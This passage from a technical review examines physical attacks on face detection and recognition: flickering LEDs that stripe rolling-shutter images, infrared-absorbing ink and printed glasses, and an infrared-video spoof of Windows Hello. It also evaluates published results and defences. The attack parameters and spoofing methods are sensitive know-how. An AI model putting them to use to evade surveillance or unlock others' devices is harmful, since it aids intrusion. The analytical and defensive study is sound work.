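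Their formulas also leave out the exposure time, which matters unless it is very short. Köhler and colleagues, who shone a flashing laser into the lens, include it. In simplified form, their count of the rows that a flash reaches is

N = (t_on + t_e) / t_d,

where t_on is the length of the flash. For the example lamp this gives 75 rows with at least some light and only 25 that are completely dark. As the exposure gets longer, the lit bands widen and the dark ones shrink. Once the exposure is longer than the lamp's off time, no row is completely dark.

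Banding also occurs without an attacker, so a striped picture does not prove an attack. Köhler and colleagues mention dimmable indoor LEDs, which often dim by switching on and off, and *RIFLE* (2025) describes the same stripes in phone photographs of screens.

### The detection tests

The first version of the LED attack appeared at a conference in December 2020. In *An Illumination Modulation-Based Adversarial Attack Against Automated Face Recognition System*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) reported success rates of 92.13% for preventing detection and 82% for what they called an escape attack. Fang, a co-author of that paper, and his colleagues repeated and extended the work in 2023.

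The researchers photographed three volunteers, two men and one woman aged 20 to 22, with a Huawei Mate 20 phone. For the main test, they took 100 pictures of each person under ordinary LED light and 100 under each of six pulse periods, with the face 18 centimetres from the camera. They later varied the distance and rotated the camera to change the angle of the bands. The table shows the share of pictures in which each detector failed to find the face.

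| Condition | dlib | MTCNN | RetinaFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse period 1,000 µs | 92.77% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,200 µs | 97.33% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,400 µs | 96.67% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,600 µs | 97.33% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,800 µs | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,000 µs | 97.67% | 100% | 100% |
| Distance 18 cm | 97.67% | 100% | 100% |
| Distance 23 cm | 95.67% | 100% | 100% |
| Distance 28 cm | 92.67% | 100% | 100% |
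| Bands at 45°, 90° or −45° | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All three detectors found every face under ordinary LED light. If the camera settings were the same in both conditions, neither the short exposure nor the closeness of the faces was the sole cause of the failures.

dlib's older detector held out slightly better than the two neural networks, the reverse of their usual order in poor light. Fang and colleagues don't explain this. One possibility is that the networks had seen hardly any striped faces in training, whereas dlib's detector adds up edges from the whole face and can sometimes gather enough from the bright bands. The difference is small, and the detector still missed more than nine faces in ten.

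The number of pictures is less clear for the distance test than for the pulse-period test. According to the paper, the distance test used ten pictures of each volunteer per lighting condition, or 30 striped pictures at each distance. No whole number out of 30 gives 97.67%, 95.67% or 92.67%, but 293, 287 and 278 out of 300 do, so the test may have used more pictures than the paper states. The 92.77% reported for the shortest pulse period is probably a misprint for 92.67%, since no whole number out of 300 gives 92.77%.

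The result for tilted bands comes from nine striped pictures per angle. Rotating the camera also tilts the face in the picture, which by itself makes detection harder. Fang and colleagues don't say whether they turned the pictures upright before running the detectors, so the effect of band angle is uncertain.

A larger gap is that all the faces were very close to the camera. The researchers liken 18 cm to unlocking a phone, 23 cm to unlocking a computer and 28 cm to a door camera, but people often stand further than 28 cm from a door camera. Distance changes the pattern because a face shrinks in the image as it moves away, while the bands keep the same width. A face that spans 1,000 rows at 18 cm spans only 90 at 2 metres. If each flicker cycle covers 100 rows, the nearer face has ten dark bands and the distant one has about one.

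The position of that single band then matters. Köhler and colleagues note that bands drift from frame to frame unless the flicker frequency is a whole multiple of the camera's frame rate. A drifting band would cover the eyes in some frames and the chin in others, so a video system would have several chances to find the face.

### Wide bands and narrow bands

Fang and colleagues used slow flicker to stop detection and faster flicker to disturb recognition. With pulse periods of 1,000 µs or more, the dark bands are wide enough to hide parts of the eyes, nose and mouth. The researchers aimed to cover a third or a quarter of the area around these features, since a detector can fail long before the whole face is dark. The borders of the bands also add long straight edges that a face doesn't normally have.

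Covering the whole face with one dark band would be more reliable, but people would notice the flicker. If a face spans 500 rows and the row delay is 10 µs, the lamp must stay off for at least 5,000 µs. At a duty cycle of 0.5, it would then flash only 100 times a second, below the limit of 200. The attack therefore breaks up the face with several bands. *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks for deep learning computer vision systems* (2023), a survey from the same group, also describes lowering the frequency to widen the dark bands.

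Narrow bands leave enough of each feature visible for the detector to draw a box. The software then places landmarks and computes an embedding from a face crossed by many false contours. Fang and colleagues expect these contours to pull landmarks away from the real edges of the eyes and mouth. A shifted landmark would tilt or resize the aligned crop, and the stripes would change the embedding even if the alignment were perfect.

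The experiments support only part of this account. They measured the distance between embeddings but not landmark error, so they don't show how much each of the two effects contributed. A simple check would have been to align the striped pictures using landmarks from pictures taken in steady light and measure how much of the damage remained.

The researchers also didn't explore the boundary between the two effects. At a pulse period of 1,000 µs, MTCNN and RetinaFace found no faces at all. At 800 µs, the researchers treated faces as detectable and tested recognition. They don't report how often each detector found a face at 800 or 600 µs.

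### Two people who match under the same lamp

The "dodging" test compared photos of two different people, both taken under the flickering lamp, and counted a success if the system identified them as the same person.

The researchers used ten pictures of each volunteer for each lighting condition. Under ordinary light, all three recognition models told the volunteers apart without error.

| Condition | dlib | FaceNet | ArcFace |
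|---|---|---|---|
| 600 µs, 18 cm | 89% | 100% | 69.33% |
| 800 µs, 18 cm | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 800 µs, 23 cm | 90.66% | 100% | 100% |
| 800 µs, 28 cm | 90.32% | 100% | 100% |

Three volunteers form only three pairs of people. Ten pictures of each person give 100 combinations per pair, and the percentages fit a total of 300, apart from small rounding errors. The test for mix-ups therefore repeats the same three pairs many times with different pictures.

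Even so, the effect on these three people was strong, most likely because the stripes appear in both pictures and dominate the embedding, obscuring the differences between the faces. Wider stripes should obscure them more, and dlib and ArcFace did make more errors at 800 µs than at 600 µs.

To break in, the attacker would have to control the lamp when the system records the legitimate user's face, as Fang and colleagues assume, and again when the attacker arrives. If the user enrolled in ordinary light, the system would compare a striped face with one without stripes. The paper doesn't test that case, and there is no reason to expect the same match rates, because the two images wouldn't share stripes.

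### The shutter speed of 1/4000 second

Fang and colleagues set the phone to an exposure time of 1/4000 second (250 µs) and a light sensitivity of ISO 3200, which is a high gain. This is an unusual choice indoors, because an exposure of 1/100 second at ISO 80 would produce an equally bright image with less noise by collecting 40 times as much light.

The short exposure makes the deep bands possible. At a pulse period of 1,000 µs, the lamp is off for 500 µs at a time, so a 250 µs exposure can fit inside the dark half of the cycle. A 10,000 µs exposure (1/100 second) spans exactly ten cycles, so every row collects light for a total of 5,000 µs no matter when it starts, and the bands vanish.

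Between these cases, the strength of the bands depends on what is left over after the whole cycles. Let r be the remainder when the exposure time t_e is divided by the pulse period T. The whole cycles contribute equally to every row, so only the remaining time r can make a difference. For a lamp with a duty cycle of 0.5, the difference between the brightest and darkest rows, as a share of the mean brightness, is

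2 · min(r, T − r) / t_e.

An exposure of 1/120 second, or 8,333 µs, contains eight whole cycles of 1,000 µs and a remainder of 333 µs. The difference is 2 · 333 / 8,333, or about 8%. The table applies the formula to other exposures and to a slower lamp. These values are this reference's own calculations, not measurements from any of the studies. They assume an ideal lamp that switches instantly between fully on and fully off, with no other light in the room.

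| Exposure time | Bands at a pulse period of 1,000 µs | Bands at a pulse period of 1,800 µs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4000 s (250 µs) | 200% | 200% |
| 1/750 s (1,333 µs) | 50% | 70% |
| 1/250 s (4,000 µs) | 0% | 20% |
| 1/120 s (8,333 µs) | 8% | 16% |
| 1/100 s (10,000 µs) | 0% | 16% |
| 1/30 s (33,333 µs) | 2% | 5% |

A value of 200% means that rows range from black to twice the mean brightness. The zeros occur only when the exposure spans a whole number of cycles, so a small change in the lamp's frequency would bring back faint bands. But the difference cannot exceed T / t_e. At an exposure of 1/100 second, even the slowest lamp in the detection tests, with a pulse period of 2,000 µs, could make the rows differ by at most 20%.

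Bands of 8% are unlikely to hide a face. If a cheek has a pixel value of 120 and the eye socket 60, the cheek would vary between about 115 and 125 and the socket between 58 and 62, so the socket would still be far darker than the cheek in every row. The bands could add a little noise to the landmarks or embedding, but Fang and colleagues' results don't cover bands this faint.

Measurements on objects show the same dependence on exposure. Sayles and colleagues lit a coffee mug with coloured LEDs, using flicker designed to make an image classifier label it a perfume bottle. About 94% of attempts succeeded at exposures of 1/750 second or shorter, and none succeeded at exposures longer than 1/250 second. They had designed separate light signals for different exposure times, so the attack failed at longer exposures even with flicker designed for them. *VDFP* (2026), a paper on removing stripes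 from video, similarly reports that shorter exposures typically make this banding worse.

### Cameras with automatic exposure

Most indoor cameras adjust their exposure time to the available light, which is weaker than daylight. In the Privacy Visor test, the camera set its exposure time to a tenth of a second in a dim room. At that exposure, a 2,000 µs lamp could produce a difference of at most 2% between rows.

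A well-lit office is a less clear case. Köhler and colleagues calculate the exposure time as

t_e = H / E,

where E is the amount of ambient light and H the amount of exposure that the camera needs. They found that their surveillance camera would choose 32 µs on a sunny day and 200 µs on a cloudy one. If the cloudy sky gave 10,000 lux, the same camera at the same gain would need about 4,000 µs in an office at 500 lux and 20,000 µs in a room at 100 lux.

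At an exposure of 4,000 µs, bands can still be clearly visible. With a pulse period of 1,600 µs, the ideal-lamp formula gives a 40% difference between rows, from 80% to 120% of the mean. The cheek in the example would range from 96 to 144 and the eye socket from 48 to 72, so the eye would still be darker than the cheek. These bands would disturb the image much less than black ones, but only a test could show whether some detectors would fail.

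Other light in the room weakens the bands further. In Sayles and colleagues' model, steady light adds the same amount to every row, and only the attacker's lamp varies. If steady light provides half of the total, a 40% difference shrinks to 20%. Fang and colleagues write that their attack still worked with daylight from windows and additional lamps, but they give no success rates or light levels for these conditions.

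The attack thus needs a short exposure and a lamp that outshines all other light, which rarely occur together. Daylight overwhelms the lamp outdoors, where exposures are short, and exposures are usually long indoors, where the lamp may be the main light. The exceptions are cameras set to a short exposure, for example to avoid motion blur, and places where the lamp is so bright that the camera shortens the exposure automatically.

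The detection failure rates of 92% to 100% come from tests on close faces at an exposure of 1/4000 second. They are a poor estimate of how often detection would fail with an ordinary indoor camera on automatic settings.

### Later rolling-shutter attacks

No independent group appears to have published a repeat of Fang and colleagues' detection test with other cameras, ordinary exposure settings and more people. Research since then has mostly focused on vehicles and on light aimed at the lens.

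Köhler and colleagues' laser study remains the broadest test of different cameras. All seven rolling-shutter cameras they tested, from cheap home cameras to an iPhone 7, recorded stripes, while a camera with a global shutter, which exposes all rows at once, did not. To measure the effect on object detectors, they overlaid recorded stripes on traffic and surveillance videos. At 750 flashes a second and an exposure of 200 µs, the stripes hid 51% of the objects, which included people and vehicles, from one detector and 82% from another. The study includes face detection only as an illustration.

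A laser aimed at the lens depends less on room lighting, because it adds bright stripes to a picture that the ambient light already exposes. It can work outdoors, where a flickering room lamp would not, but the attacker has to keep the beam on the camera.

*L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this longer range to attack a vehicle's camera with laser stripes, which activate a printed pattern that is harmless until they appear. It reports an average success rate of 91.9% at 50 metres against systems that recognise road objects.

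In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) target temporal high dynamic range (HDR), a camera feature that could complicate the protection that long exposures give. Many cameras use it to keep detail in both bright and dark areas, by taking several pictures with different exposure times and merging them. A pulsed light pointed at the camera can reach some of these exposures much more than others, which may make the merged picture too dark or too bright. The researchers found extreme darkening in 50.0% of frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and 33.7% from a home security camera.

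This attack doesn't rely on row-by-row exposure, and the tests measured image brightness and driving scenes, not face detection. But it suggests that flickering room lights could affect HDR cameras. Such a camera may include a short exposure even indoors, and that exposure could contain deep bands even though the longer ones average them out. How much of the banding reaches the final picture would depend on how the camera merges the exposures. Nobody seems to have tested this possibility on faces.

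## Cameras that light the face with their own infrared

Many laptops that log users in by face, and many cameras that watch drivers for signs of tiredness, light the face with a near-infrared source next to the lens, usually at 850 or 940 nm, and record the reflected light. A flickering ceiling lamp or a projected pattern of visible light hardly affects such a camera, but sunlight and certain materials can. In three security studies from 2023 to 2025, researchers misled systems of this kind or the recognition models designed for them. The attacks in all three studies required the system to find the face first, so they offer almost no evidence about detection failure.

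### How the camera isolates its own light

The first protection is a filter that passes a narrow band around the infrared source's wavelength and blocks other light. White LED lamps emit almost nothing at 850 nm, so very little of their light reaches the sensor. Incandescent lamps and the sun emit a lot of light at that wavelength, and the filter lets it through.

Choosing between 850 nm and 940 nm infrared is a compromise. Silicon sensors are more sensitive at 850 nm, but an 850 nm source has a faint red glow. A 940 nm source has no visible glow, and water vapour in the air absorbs part of the sunlight at that wavelength, so sunlight interferes less with a camera in a car. *Red Bleed* (Hu, Wang and Chang, 2025) gives 850 nm as the wavelength for Windows Hello, Microsoft's face login.

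The second protection is subtraction. Microsoft's *KSPROPERTY_CAMERACONTROL_EXTENDED_FACEAUTH_MODE*, a specification for camera drivers, requires a face-login camera either to switch its source on and off in alternate frames or to deliver an image without the ambient infrared. The three Windows Hello cameras that Hu and colleagues tested all blinked at half their frame rate, for example 15 times a second at 30 frames a second, so the source lit every second frame. For a pixel on the face, the two frames record

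lit = k · T · ρ · (S + A) and unlit = k · T · ρ · A,

where S is the light from the camera's source, A the ambient infrared, ρ the share of infrared that the skin reflects, T the exposure time and k the gain. Subtracting one from the other leaves k · T · ρ · S, which doesn't depend on the ambient light. Suppose the source gives both cheeks a value of 100 and a desk lamp adds 40 to the left one. The cheeks read 140 and 100 in the lit frame, and 40 and 0 in the unlit frame. After subtraction, both are 100 and the lamp has disappeared.

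Microsoft's *Windows Hello face authentication* describes four steps for processing the infrared image. The software finds the face and its landmarks, checks that the head is turned no more than 15 degrees away from the device, samples differences between light and dark at thousands of places around the landmarks, and compares the result with the enrolled user's. A misplaced landmark would shift the sampling points and could cause a rejection even when the camera has a clear view of the face. Microsoft states that the system recognises a single enrolled user more than 95% of the time. The failures, fewer than one attempt in 20, could come from any of the four steps.

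### When sunlight is too strong to subtract

Subtracting a frame taken with the infrared source off from one taken with it on works only if neither frame clips. Strong sunlight delivers roughly 0.9 watts per square metre for each nanometre of wavelength near 850 nm, so a filter 50 nm wide passes about 45 watts per square metre. If a laptop's source delivers 2 watts per square metre to the face, the sun is more than 22 times as strong. If the source alone would give a cheek a pixel value of 100, the sun would add 2,250, so both frames would clip to 255 and their difference would be zero.

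The camera can avoid clipping by shortening the exposure, but it then records less of its own infrared light too. To bring the cheek down to 250 in the lit frame, it has to cut the exposure to about a ninth. The source then adds only 11 levels on the cheek and 5 in an eye socket that reflects half as much, so most of the contrast that a detector needs is lost. Photon noise adds about 3 levels to the difference, assuming a pixel that holds 10,000 electrons when full.

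The system might still find a sunlit face if its software uses the unlit frame, because the sun lights the face in that frame too. The face would then have shadows that the camera's own source would not have produced.

Movement and changing light cause smaller errors. At 30 frames a second, a head moving at 10 centimetres a second travels about 3 millimetres between the lit and unlit frames, so subtraction leaves a bright or dark line along every sunlit edge. In a car, the shadow of a tree may cross the driver's face between the two frames, changing the ambient light. Light from an infrared lamp worn by a person also passes the filter if its wavelength matches, and if it clips the same pixels in both frames, subtraction cannot recover the lost detail.

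Microsoft's advice suggests that side light remains a problem in practice. Microsoft describes Windows Hello's infrared images as consistent in low light and next to a window or desk lamp, but in its tips for failed logins it lists harsh light from one side as a possible cause.

### Glasses, reflectors and make-up

Materials that look alike to people can differ greatly in infrared. Duo's *The Invisible World of Near-Infrared Authentication* notes that veins show more clearly through the skin, and Microsoft's tips say that an infrared camera can see some unusual make-up. Subtraction doesn't help because these materials change how the face reflects the camera's own light.

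Many dark sunglasses let near-infrared through, which is useful for monitoring drivers. *The Invisible Threat* (George and Marcel, 2025) lists better visibility through glasses among the advantages of near-infrared face recognition. A lens that absorbs infrared dims the camera's light twice, on the way to the eye and on the way back. If the lens transmits 30% each way, the camera receives only 9% of the light it would receive without the lens, and an eye with a pixel value of 60 drops to about 5.

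That may hide the eyes, but a detector can still find the face using the nose, mouth and jaw. For a login camera, the main risk is then a misplaced eye landmark or an unfamiliar representation. A driver monitor can fail completely, because it needs the eyes to judge whether the driver is awake and looking at the road.

Glasses frames made of retroreflective material, like that on road signs, send most of the camera's infrared light back towards its source. Because the lens sits right next to the source, the frames can look many times brighter than the skin and saturate the sensor. Subtracting an image taken with the infrared off doesn't remove this glare, because the glare appears only when the infrared is on. The effect depends on distance. If the source and lens are 2 centimetres apart, the angle between them, seen from the face, is 2.3 degrees at 50 centimetres and 0.6 degrees at 2 metres.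 A material that returns light in a very narrow cone may therefore dazzle a surveillance camera across a room more than a laptop camera at arm's length.

Companies sell infrared-blocking and infrared-reflecting glasses as protection against face recognition. A photograph of a black lens or a glaring frame is evidence that the material affects infrared, but not that a detector misses the face. Testing the sellers' claim would require comparing detection rates for the same people wearing these glasses, ordinary glasses and no glasses.

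### Reports of missed faces

According to a notice reproduced by BugZero, owners of Dell's Latitude 7220 Rugged Extreme tablet had difficulty with face login in direct sunlight, and engineers attributed this to interference with the infrared sensor. The notice covers one product and gives no failure rate. This and the other available reports of trouble in sunlight do not establish that detection fails.

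Microsoft's guidance suggests a problem with recognition instead. It recommends an additional enrolment for people who sometimes wear certain types of glasses, or who use the device in places with a lot of ambient infrared, such as outdoors in the sun. This gives the system another stored representation to compare with. The extra enrolment can help only if the software still finds the face and its landmarks in those conditions, so Microsoft presumably expects it to do so at least some of the time.

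Neither source shows how a driver monitor would perform. A driver monitor has to keep finding the eyes for the whole journey as the direction of the sunlight changes, whereas a laptop has to find a face only once, and its user can move out of the sun or try again.

Some attacks on face detection target systems that use thermal cameras, which need no lamp because they record the heat that a face emits, at roughly ten times the wavelength of near-infrared. InsightFace's *July 2026 Face Detection Papers* (2026) summarises VIPatch, which combines a patterned face mask with a sticker that resembles a plaster to attack detectors that merge a visible image with a thermal one. Its success rates in physical tests were between 97% and 100%, depending on the detectors, and the mask still had an 80% success rate against the visible image at 12,000 lux. A sticker that changes the heat pattern may look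 normal to an active near-infrared camera, so these rates don't apply to laptops or driver monitors.

### Printed glasses in the dark

In *Accessorize in the Dark*, presented at the ESORICS security conference in 2023, Cohen and Sharif attacked face recognition. They calculated grey patterns, printed them and attached them to the frames of real glasses. The patterns work because the printed greys reflect different amounts of the camera's infrared. Cohen and Sharif aligned and cropped the faces before recognition and do not report whether the glasses affected detection or landmarks.

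The models they attacked compare an infrared picture with a gallery of visible-light pictures and name the most similar person. Let g(i) be the embedding of the attacker's own gallery picture, g(j) that of another person, and f(a′) the embedding of the attacker wearing the glasses. The program looked for a pattern that makes

max cos(f(a′), g(j)) − cos(f(a′), g(i))

as large as possible, where the maximum runs over everyone except the attacker. Dodging succeeds as soon as this difference is positive, because someone else then ranks first. To make the pattern survive real conditions, the program also tested it with small shifts of the glasses and on several pictures of the attacker, and penalised sharp transitions and greys that the printer could not produce.

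In the physical test, three people wore the glasses in a dark room lit by infrared LEDs. Cohen and Sharif made a separate pair for each combination of person, model and aim (dodging or impersonation), and took ten pictures of each pair. Across the six models, dodging succeeded in 177 of 180 pictures, or 98.33%, and impersonating a randomly chosen person succeeded in 140 of 180, or 77.77%.

The impersonation rate is less precise than it would be with 180 independent pictures, because success depended mostly on the pair of glasses. Of the 18 pairs, 12 worked in all ten of their pictures and two worked in none. Three of the pairs targeted a model that had received extra training on disturbed images as a defence. One of them worked every time, and the other two worked in only one of their 20 pictures. The defence barely affected dodging, which still succeeded in 29 of 30 pictures.

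These figures also don't measure how often the glasses would unlock a device. The models always return the closest match, however weak the similarity, whereas a login system accepts a face only if the similarity is above a threshold. If the attacker's similarity is 0.25 to the victim and 0.20 to everyone else, the attack counts as an impersonation, but a device that requires 0.40 would stay locked.

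An attacker also needs to know the model. When Cohen and Sharif tested glasses made for one version of the LightCNN network against another version, dodging succeeded in 23% to 63% of pictures. Glasses made for LightCNN versions worked in at most 13% of pictures against ResNeSt, which has a different design.

### Ink that only the camera can see

The patterned glasses are easy to see. Xie, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models*, replaced them with a transparent ink that absorbs infrared. The ink is hard to see on skin, but an 850 nm camera records it as dark patches. This attack also targets recognition. The program places four patches on areas such as the cheeks and forehead and keeps them away from the eyes and mouth, which matter most to detectors and landmark programs.

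The program varies the position and outline of the patches, keeps the best arrangements and combines them into new ones. It needs only the names and confidence scores that the model returns. But with 40 arrangements in each of up to 200 rounds, it may need about 8,000 queries, far more than a login screen would normally allow.

For the physical test, Xie and colleagues recorded about 350 video frames while the head turned by up to 30 degrees. They compared the calculated patches with randomly placed ink and with glasses made with Cohen and Sharif's method. The table shows the share of frames in which each attack succeeded.

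| Model | Calculated ink patches | Printed glasses | Ink in random places |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeSt | 95.42% | 100.00% | 90.91% |
| LightCNN | 83.49% | 55.44% | 28.86% |
| LightCNN-DVG | 80.05% | 22.54% | 13.89% |
| LightCNN-Rob | 70.82% | 78.74% | 50.28% |

The paper reports average success rates of 82.46% for the calculated patches, 64.18% for the glasses and 45.84% for random ink. The calculated patches did better than the glasses on two models and worse on the other two. Random ink did almost as well as the calculated patches against ResNeSt, but calculating the patches raised the success rate against LightCNN-DVG from 14% to 80%.

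The program has to predict how dark the ink will look on real skin. When Xie and colleagues set the patches to black in the simulation, the physical success rate averaged about 45%. It rose by nearly 38 percentage points when they modelled how skin reflects infrared at different angles.

Xie and colleagues don't report how many people took part or the error rate for the same head movements without ink or glasses. All four models identified everyone correctly in ordinary conditions, but some failures at larger angles may have come from the pose alone. The researchers expect the effect to change with cameras that use another wavelength.

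### Red Bleed and the liveness check

With Red Bleed, Hu and colleagues attacked a complete commercial system at a different step, the liveness check. They showed the camera an infrared video of the enrolled user, so the attack had to fool only that check and needed detection, landmarks and recognition to work normally.

An ordinary screen's white backlight emits almost no infrared, so a face video that is visible to a person appears black to the login camera. Microsoft counts this as protection against photographs and screens in its description of Windows Hello. Hu and colleagues removed that protection by building a display that produces its image in 850 nm infrared light.

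Hu and colleagues enrolled 22 volunteers in Windows Hello, recorded an infrared video of each, and made 20 login attempts per person with each of three camera modules, from HP, Lenovo and Dell. All 1,320 attempts succeeded. At the 95% confidence level, success with all 22 people is consistent with a method that works on as few as 87% of people. A still infrared picture did not reliably unlock the system, so they concluded that the liveness check uses changes over time.

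Infrared videos of a victim are hard to obtain, so Hu and colleagues also trained a neural network to convert visible-light pictures into infrared ones. They tested the converted pictures only on the HP module. When the network was trained on nine matching pairs of visible and infrared pictures of the victim, 97.73% of attempts succeeded (430 of 440). All ten failures came from one volunteer, a white American, and the researchers suspect the cause was their training data, which consisted almost entirely of Asian faces. With a single pair, which still requires one real infrared picture of the victim, the success rate was 61.25%. That isn't a whole number out of 440, so this test probably included fewer people.

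The attack failed when the researchers switched on an optional setting called enhanced anti-spoofing, which also uses the colour camera. Microsoft released a fix on 8 April 2025 and has since required the colour camera to see a visible face at login.

After the fix, Windows Hello needs visible light as well as infrared. TechRadar's *Microsoft has made it harder to log in to Windows 11* reported that logins now failed in dark rooms where infrared alone used to be enough. Microsoft's *Low light sign-in for Windows Hello facial recognition* describes a remedy in which Windows briefly brightens the screen to illuminate the user if the infrared camera detects a face but the colour camera has too little light. A disturbance that hides the face from the colour camera could now block a login even if the infrared image is perfect. The user would then have to enter a PIN or use a fingerprint.

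## Defences in the camera, the image, the model and the wider system

Lighting attacks exploit different weaknesses, so a defence that stops one may not stop another. For example, an infrared-cut filter blocks the light from an infrared cap but not from a flickering ceiling lamp. A longer exposure weakens the flicker but still lets infrared through. Defences in the camera have an advantage over later ones because they act before clipping or a black band destroys detail.

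### Infrared-cut filters

Researchers disagree about filters as a defence against infrared attacks. Fang and colleagues write that infrared-cut filters easily remove the light that Zhou and colleagues shine on the face. Zhou and colleagues call filtering "not a feasible defense", because surveillance cameras need infrared at night and a filter would make the ordinary cameras used for identity checks too expensive.

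The two groups are mostly making different claims, one about what a filter does to light and the other about which cameras can have one. The argument about night vision still holds, but the one about cost is weaker now. In their 2024 survey, Wang and colleagues describe infrared attacks as often impractical because many cameras now include a filter.

In their 2025 study of traffic signs, Zimmer and colleagues write that an infrared-blocking filter would completely hide their infrared patterns from the recognition software, but they reject it for vehicles because of the cost of fitting every camera and the loss of vision in low light. They report no attack success rates with a filter in place, but their other results allow a rough estimate of its effect. Without a filter, their stronger lamp produced clearly visible patterns in ambient light of up to 1,100 lux. If only the ratio of infrared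 to ambient light matters, a filter that passes 1% of the infrared lowers this limit to 11 lux, about the level of a lit street at night. A filter that passes 10% lowers it to 110 lux, about the level of a dim room.

A good filter is therefore a strong defence for a colour camera at a well-lit door. If the camera must also work at night, the owner can keep the filter in place and light the entrance with white lamps, though these use power and may disturb neighbours. The owner could instead use an active infrared camera that subtracts ambient light.

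An attacker who knows about the infrared-blocking filter could come after dark, when many security cameras move it aside, or switch to visible light. Using a stronger infrared lamp to overcome a good filter is impractical. To make up for a 99% loss, the infrared cap would have to be 100 times as strong, and its light would quickly burn the wearer's skin.

### Longer and varied exposures

A longer exposure weakens the bands from a flickering lamp because every row then collects light from several flashes. *RIFLE* used this effect to make 105 pairs of test pictures. Each pair shows a flickering advertising screen from the same position, once with a short exposure that produced bands and once with a longer exposure that did not.

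Long exposures blur moving faces, so they suit doors better than corridors. Suppose a person's pupils are 6 centimetres apart and 60 pixels apart in the image. Someone walking across the view at 1.4 metres a second moves 14 millimetres during an exposure of 10,000 µs, which blurs the face across 14 pixels. Someone at a door who moves their head at 10 centimetres a second blurs it across one pixel.

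The attacker can respond by slowing the flicker. With a pulse period of 4,000 µs, the lamp flashes 250 times a second, still above the limit of 200 that Fang and colleagues give for human vision. By the ideal-lamp formula, a 10,000 µs exposure then leaves a 40% difference between the brightest and darkest rows. An exposure of 1/30 second limits the difference to 12% but causes more blur.

If the pulse period is known, a camera can remove the bands by using an exposure that spans a whole number of cycles. For a period of 1,800 µs, an exposure of 9,000 µs spans exactly five. Many cameras already have such a setting for lamps that flicker with the mains supply. *RIFLE* points out that a camera doesn't normally have access to a screen's flicker rate. The same is true of an attacker's lamp, but a fast light sensor beside the lens could measure the rate. An attacker could then make the flashes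 irregular, so that no exposure fits exactly.

If the exposure has to stay short, the camera can take several pictures and combine them. With an exposure of 250 µs and a pulse period of 1,000 µs, a quarter of the rows are black. If the bands fall in unrelated places each time, the chance that a given row is black in each of four pictures is 0.25⁴, or 0.4%. Software that keeps the brightest value of each pixel would recover nearly the whole face if the face stays still. An attacker could try to keep the bands in the same place by matching the flicker to the camera's frame rate, but a small random delay before each picture would prevent this.

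Neural networks can combine such pictures more carefully. *BurstDeflicker* (2025) provides training data for this, including 4,000 pairs of real photographs and 3,690 pairs with added movement. *It Takes Two* (2026) presents Flickerformer, a network that looks for repeating patterns within and between pictures and uses the direction of the bands to find the darkened areas. Both papers deal with flicker from ordinary lamps, and neither shows how well removing flicker would restore face detection under attack.

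The limitations that *BurstDeflicker* lists resemble the conditions of the flicker attack. The damage is especially severe when the flickering lamp is the only light, and restoration struggles when the available pictures together don't show the whole scene. If the camera moves too much between pictures, using several may work no better than restoring a single one.

Combining exposures can also create a new weakness, as the attacks on high dynamic range cameras showed. The software has to recognise and discard a badly lit exposure, because averaging it with the others would damage the final picture too.

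### Global shutters

A global shutter prevents stripes, as the camera comparison by Köhler and colleagues showed, but flicker can still darken the whole picture. In the example above, a 250 µs exposure that starts at a random moment has a 25% chance of falling entirely within the lamp's off time. A video camera at a door would lose a quarter of its frames, which hardly matters. But if the flicker frequency is a whole multiple of the frame rate, every exposure falls in the same part of the cycle, and the attacker may be able to darken every frame. Varying the time between frames prevents this.

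Global-shutter sensors need extra circuitry in every pixel, which tends to make them more expensive or less sensitive. They also do not protect against infrared, projected patterns or coloured light. For a door camera, a longer exposure is the cheaper defence against flicker, but a global shutter makes more sense where people move quickly and the exposure has to be short.

### Finding infrared spots in the image

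Zhou and colleagues suggest checking images for infrared spots before computing an embedding. They write that the tool they used to adjust their lamps can already find such spots, but they give no detection rate. The tool compared photographs of the same person with the lamps off and on, and it used the approximate expected position of each spot. A security camera would have neither the paired photographs nor the expected positions. The tool also aligned the face first, so it could not have worked on a face that the detector had missed.

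Without the comparison photograph, software has to judge a bright spot by its colour and shape. It could subtract the surrounding skin's colour from the spot's, then use cosine similarity to compare the result with the ratio of red, green and blue that Zhou and colleagues measured for infrared.

The comparison depends heavily on the camera. Ordinary white glare, which adds equal amounts of red, green and blue, has a similarity of 0.92 to that ratio. If another camera records infrared most strongly in red, as in the traffic-sign study, a spot might add 60 levels of red, 21 of green and 34 of blue. Its similarity would be only 0.87, so the software would rate harmless glare as more suspicious than a real infrared spot. The owner would therefore have to measure the ratio for each camera model. Even then, the colour test would miss very strong infrared, because a spot that clips all three channels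 appears white.

The spots' round shape and soft edges make them somewhat easier to detect. However, shiny skin on the nose or forehead can look similar, and an attacker who knows the test can search for spots that pass it. Zhou and colleagues note that stronger attacks had defeated nearly all the recent defences against adversarial images.

Zimmer and colleagues tested a different defence, which counts the regions in an image of a traffic sign. Their infrared patterns add many small patches to the sign, so they used Segment Anything, a program that divides a picture into regions, and treated any sign with too many regions as attacked. In a test on 54 clean and 400 attacked still pictures, the defence missed 2.05% of the attacks. It missed 25.3% in pictures from a moving car, where many signs were small.

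Those results are probably optimistic. The researchers seem to have chosen the limits using the same pictures they evaluated on, and the limits differed greatly, from 22 regions for still pictures to 9 for the moving car. An attacker could also use fewer patches. In one digital test, 32 patches were enough to make the software misread about 90% of signs, while the standard attack used 192.

Faces are harder to check this way than signs, because glasses, beards, hair and wrinkles all change the number of regions, and a few soft infrared spots may add hardly any. Shape counting might work better on the hard-edged bands from a flickering lamp, but nobody has reported testing this.

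### Removing bands from the image

Fang and colleagues tried to repair their striped pictures with a Butterworth filter, which weakens some spatial frequencies in an image and leaves others nearly unchanged. Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness changes across the picture. Narrow bands have a high frequency, and wide bands have a low one. The standard version that removes high frequencies multiplies the strength of each frequency f by

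1 / √(1 + (f / f_c)²ⁿ),

where f_c is the cut-off frequency and n sets how sharply the filter acts. If n is 2, the filter keeps 97% of the contrast at half the cut-off frequency and 24% at twice the cut-off. Fang and colleagues don't state their settings, but the results fit a filter of this kind. The table shows the share of attacked pictures in which each detector found the face after filtering.

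| Pulse period | dlib | MTCNN | RetinaFace |
|---|---|---|---|
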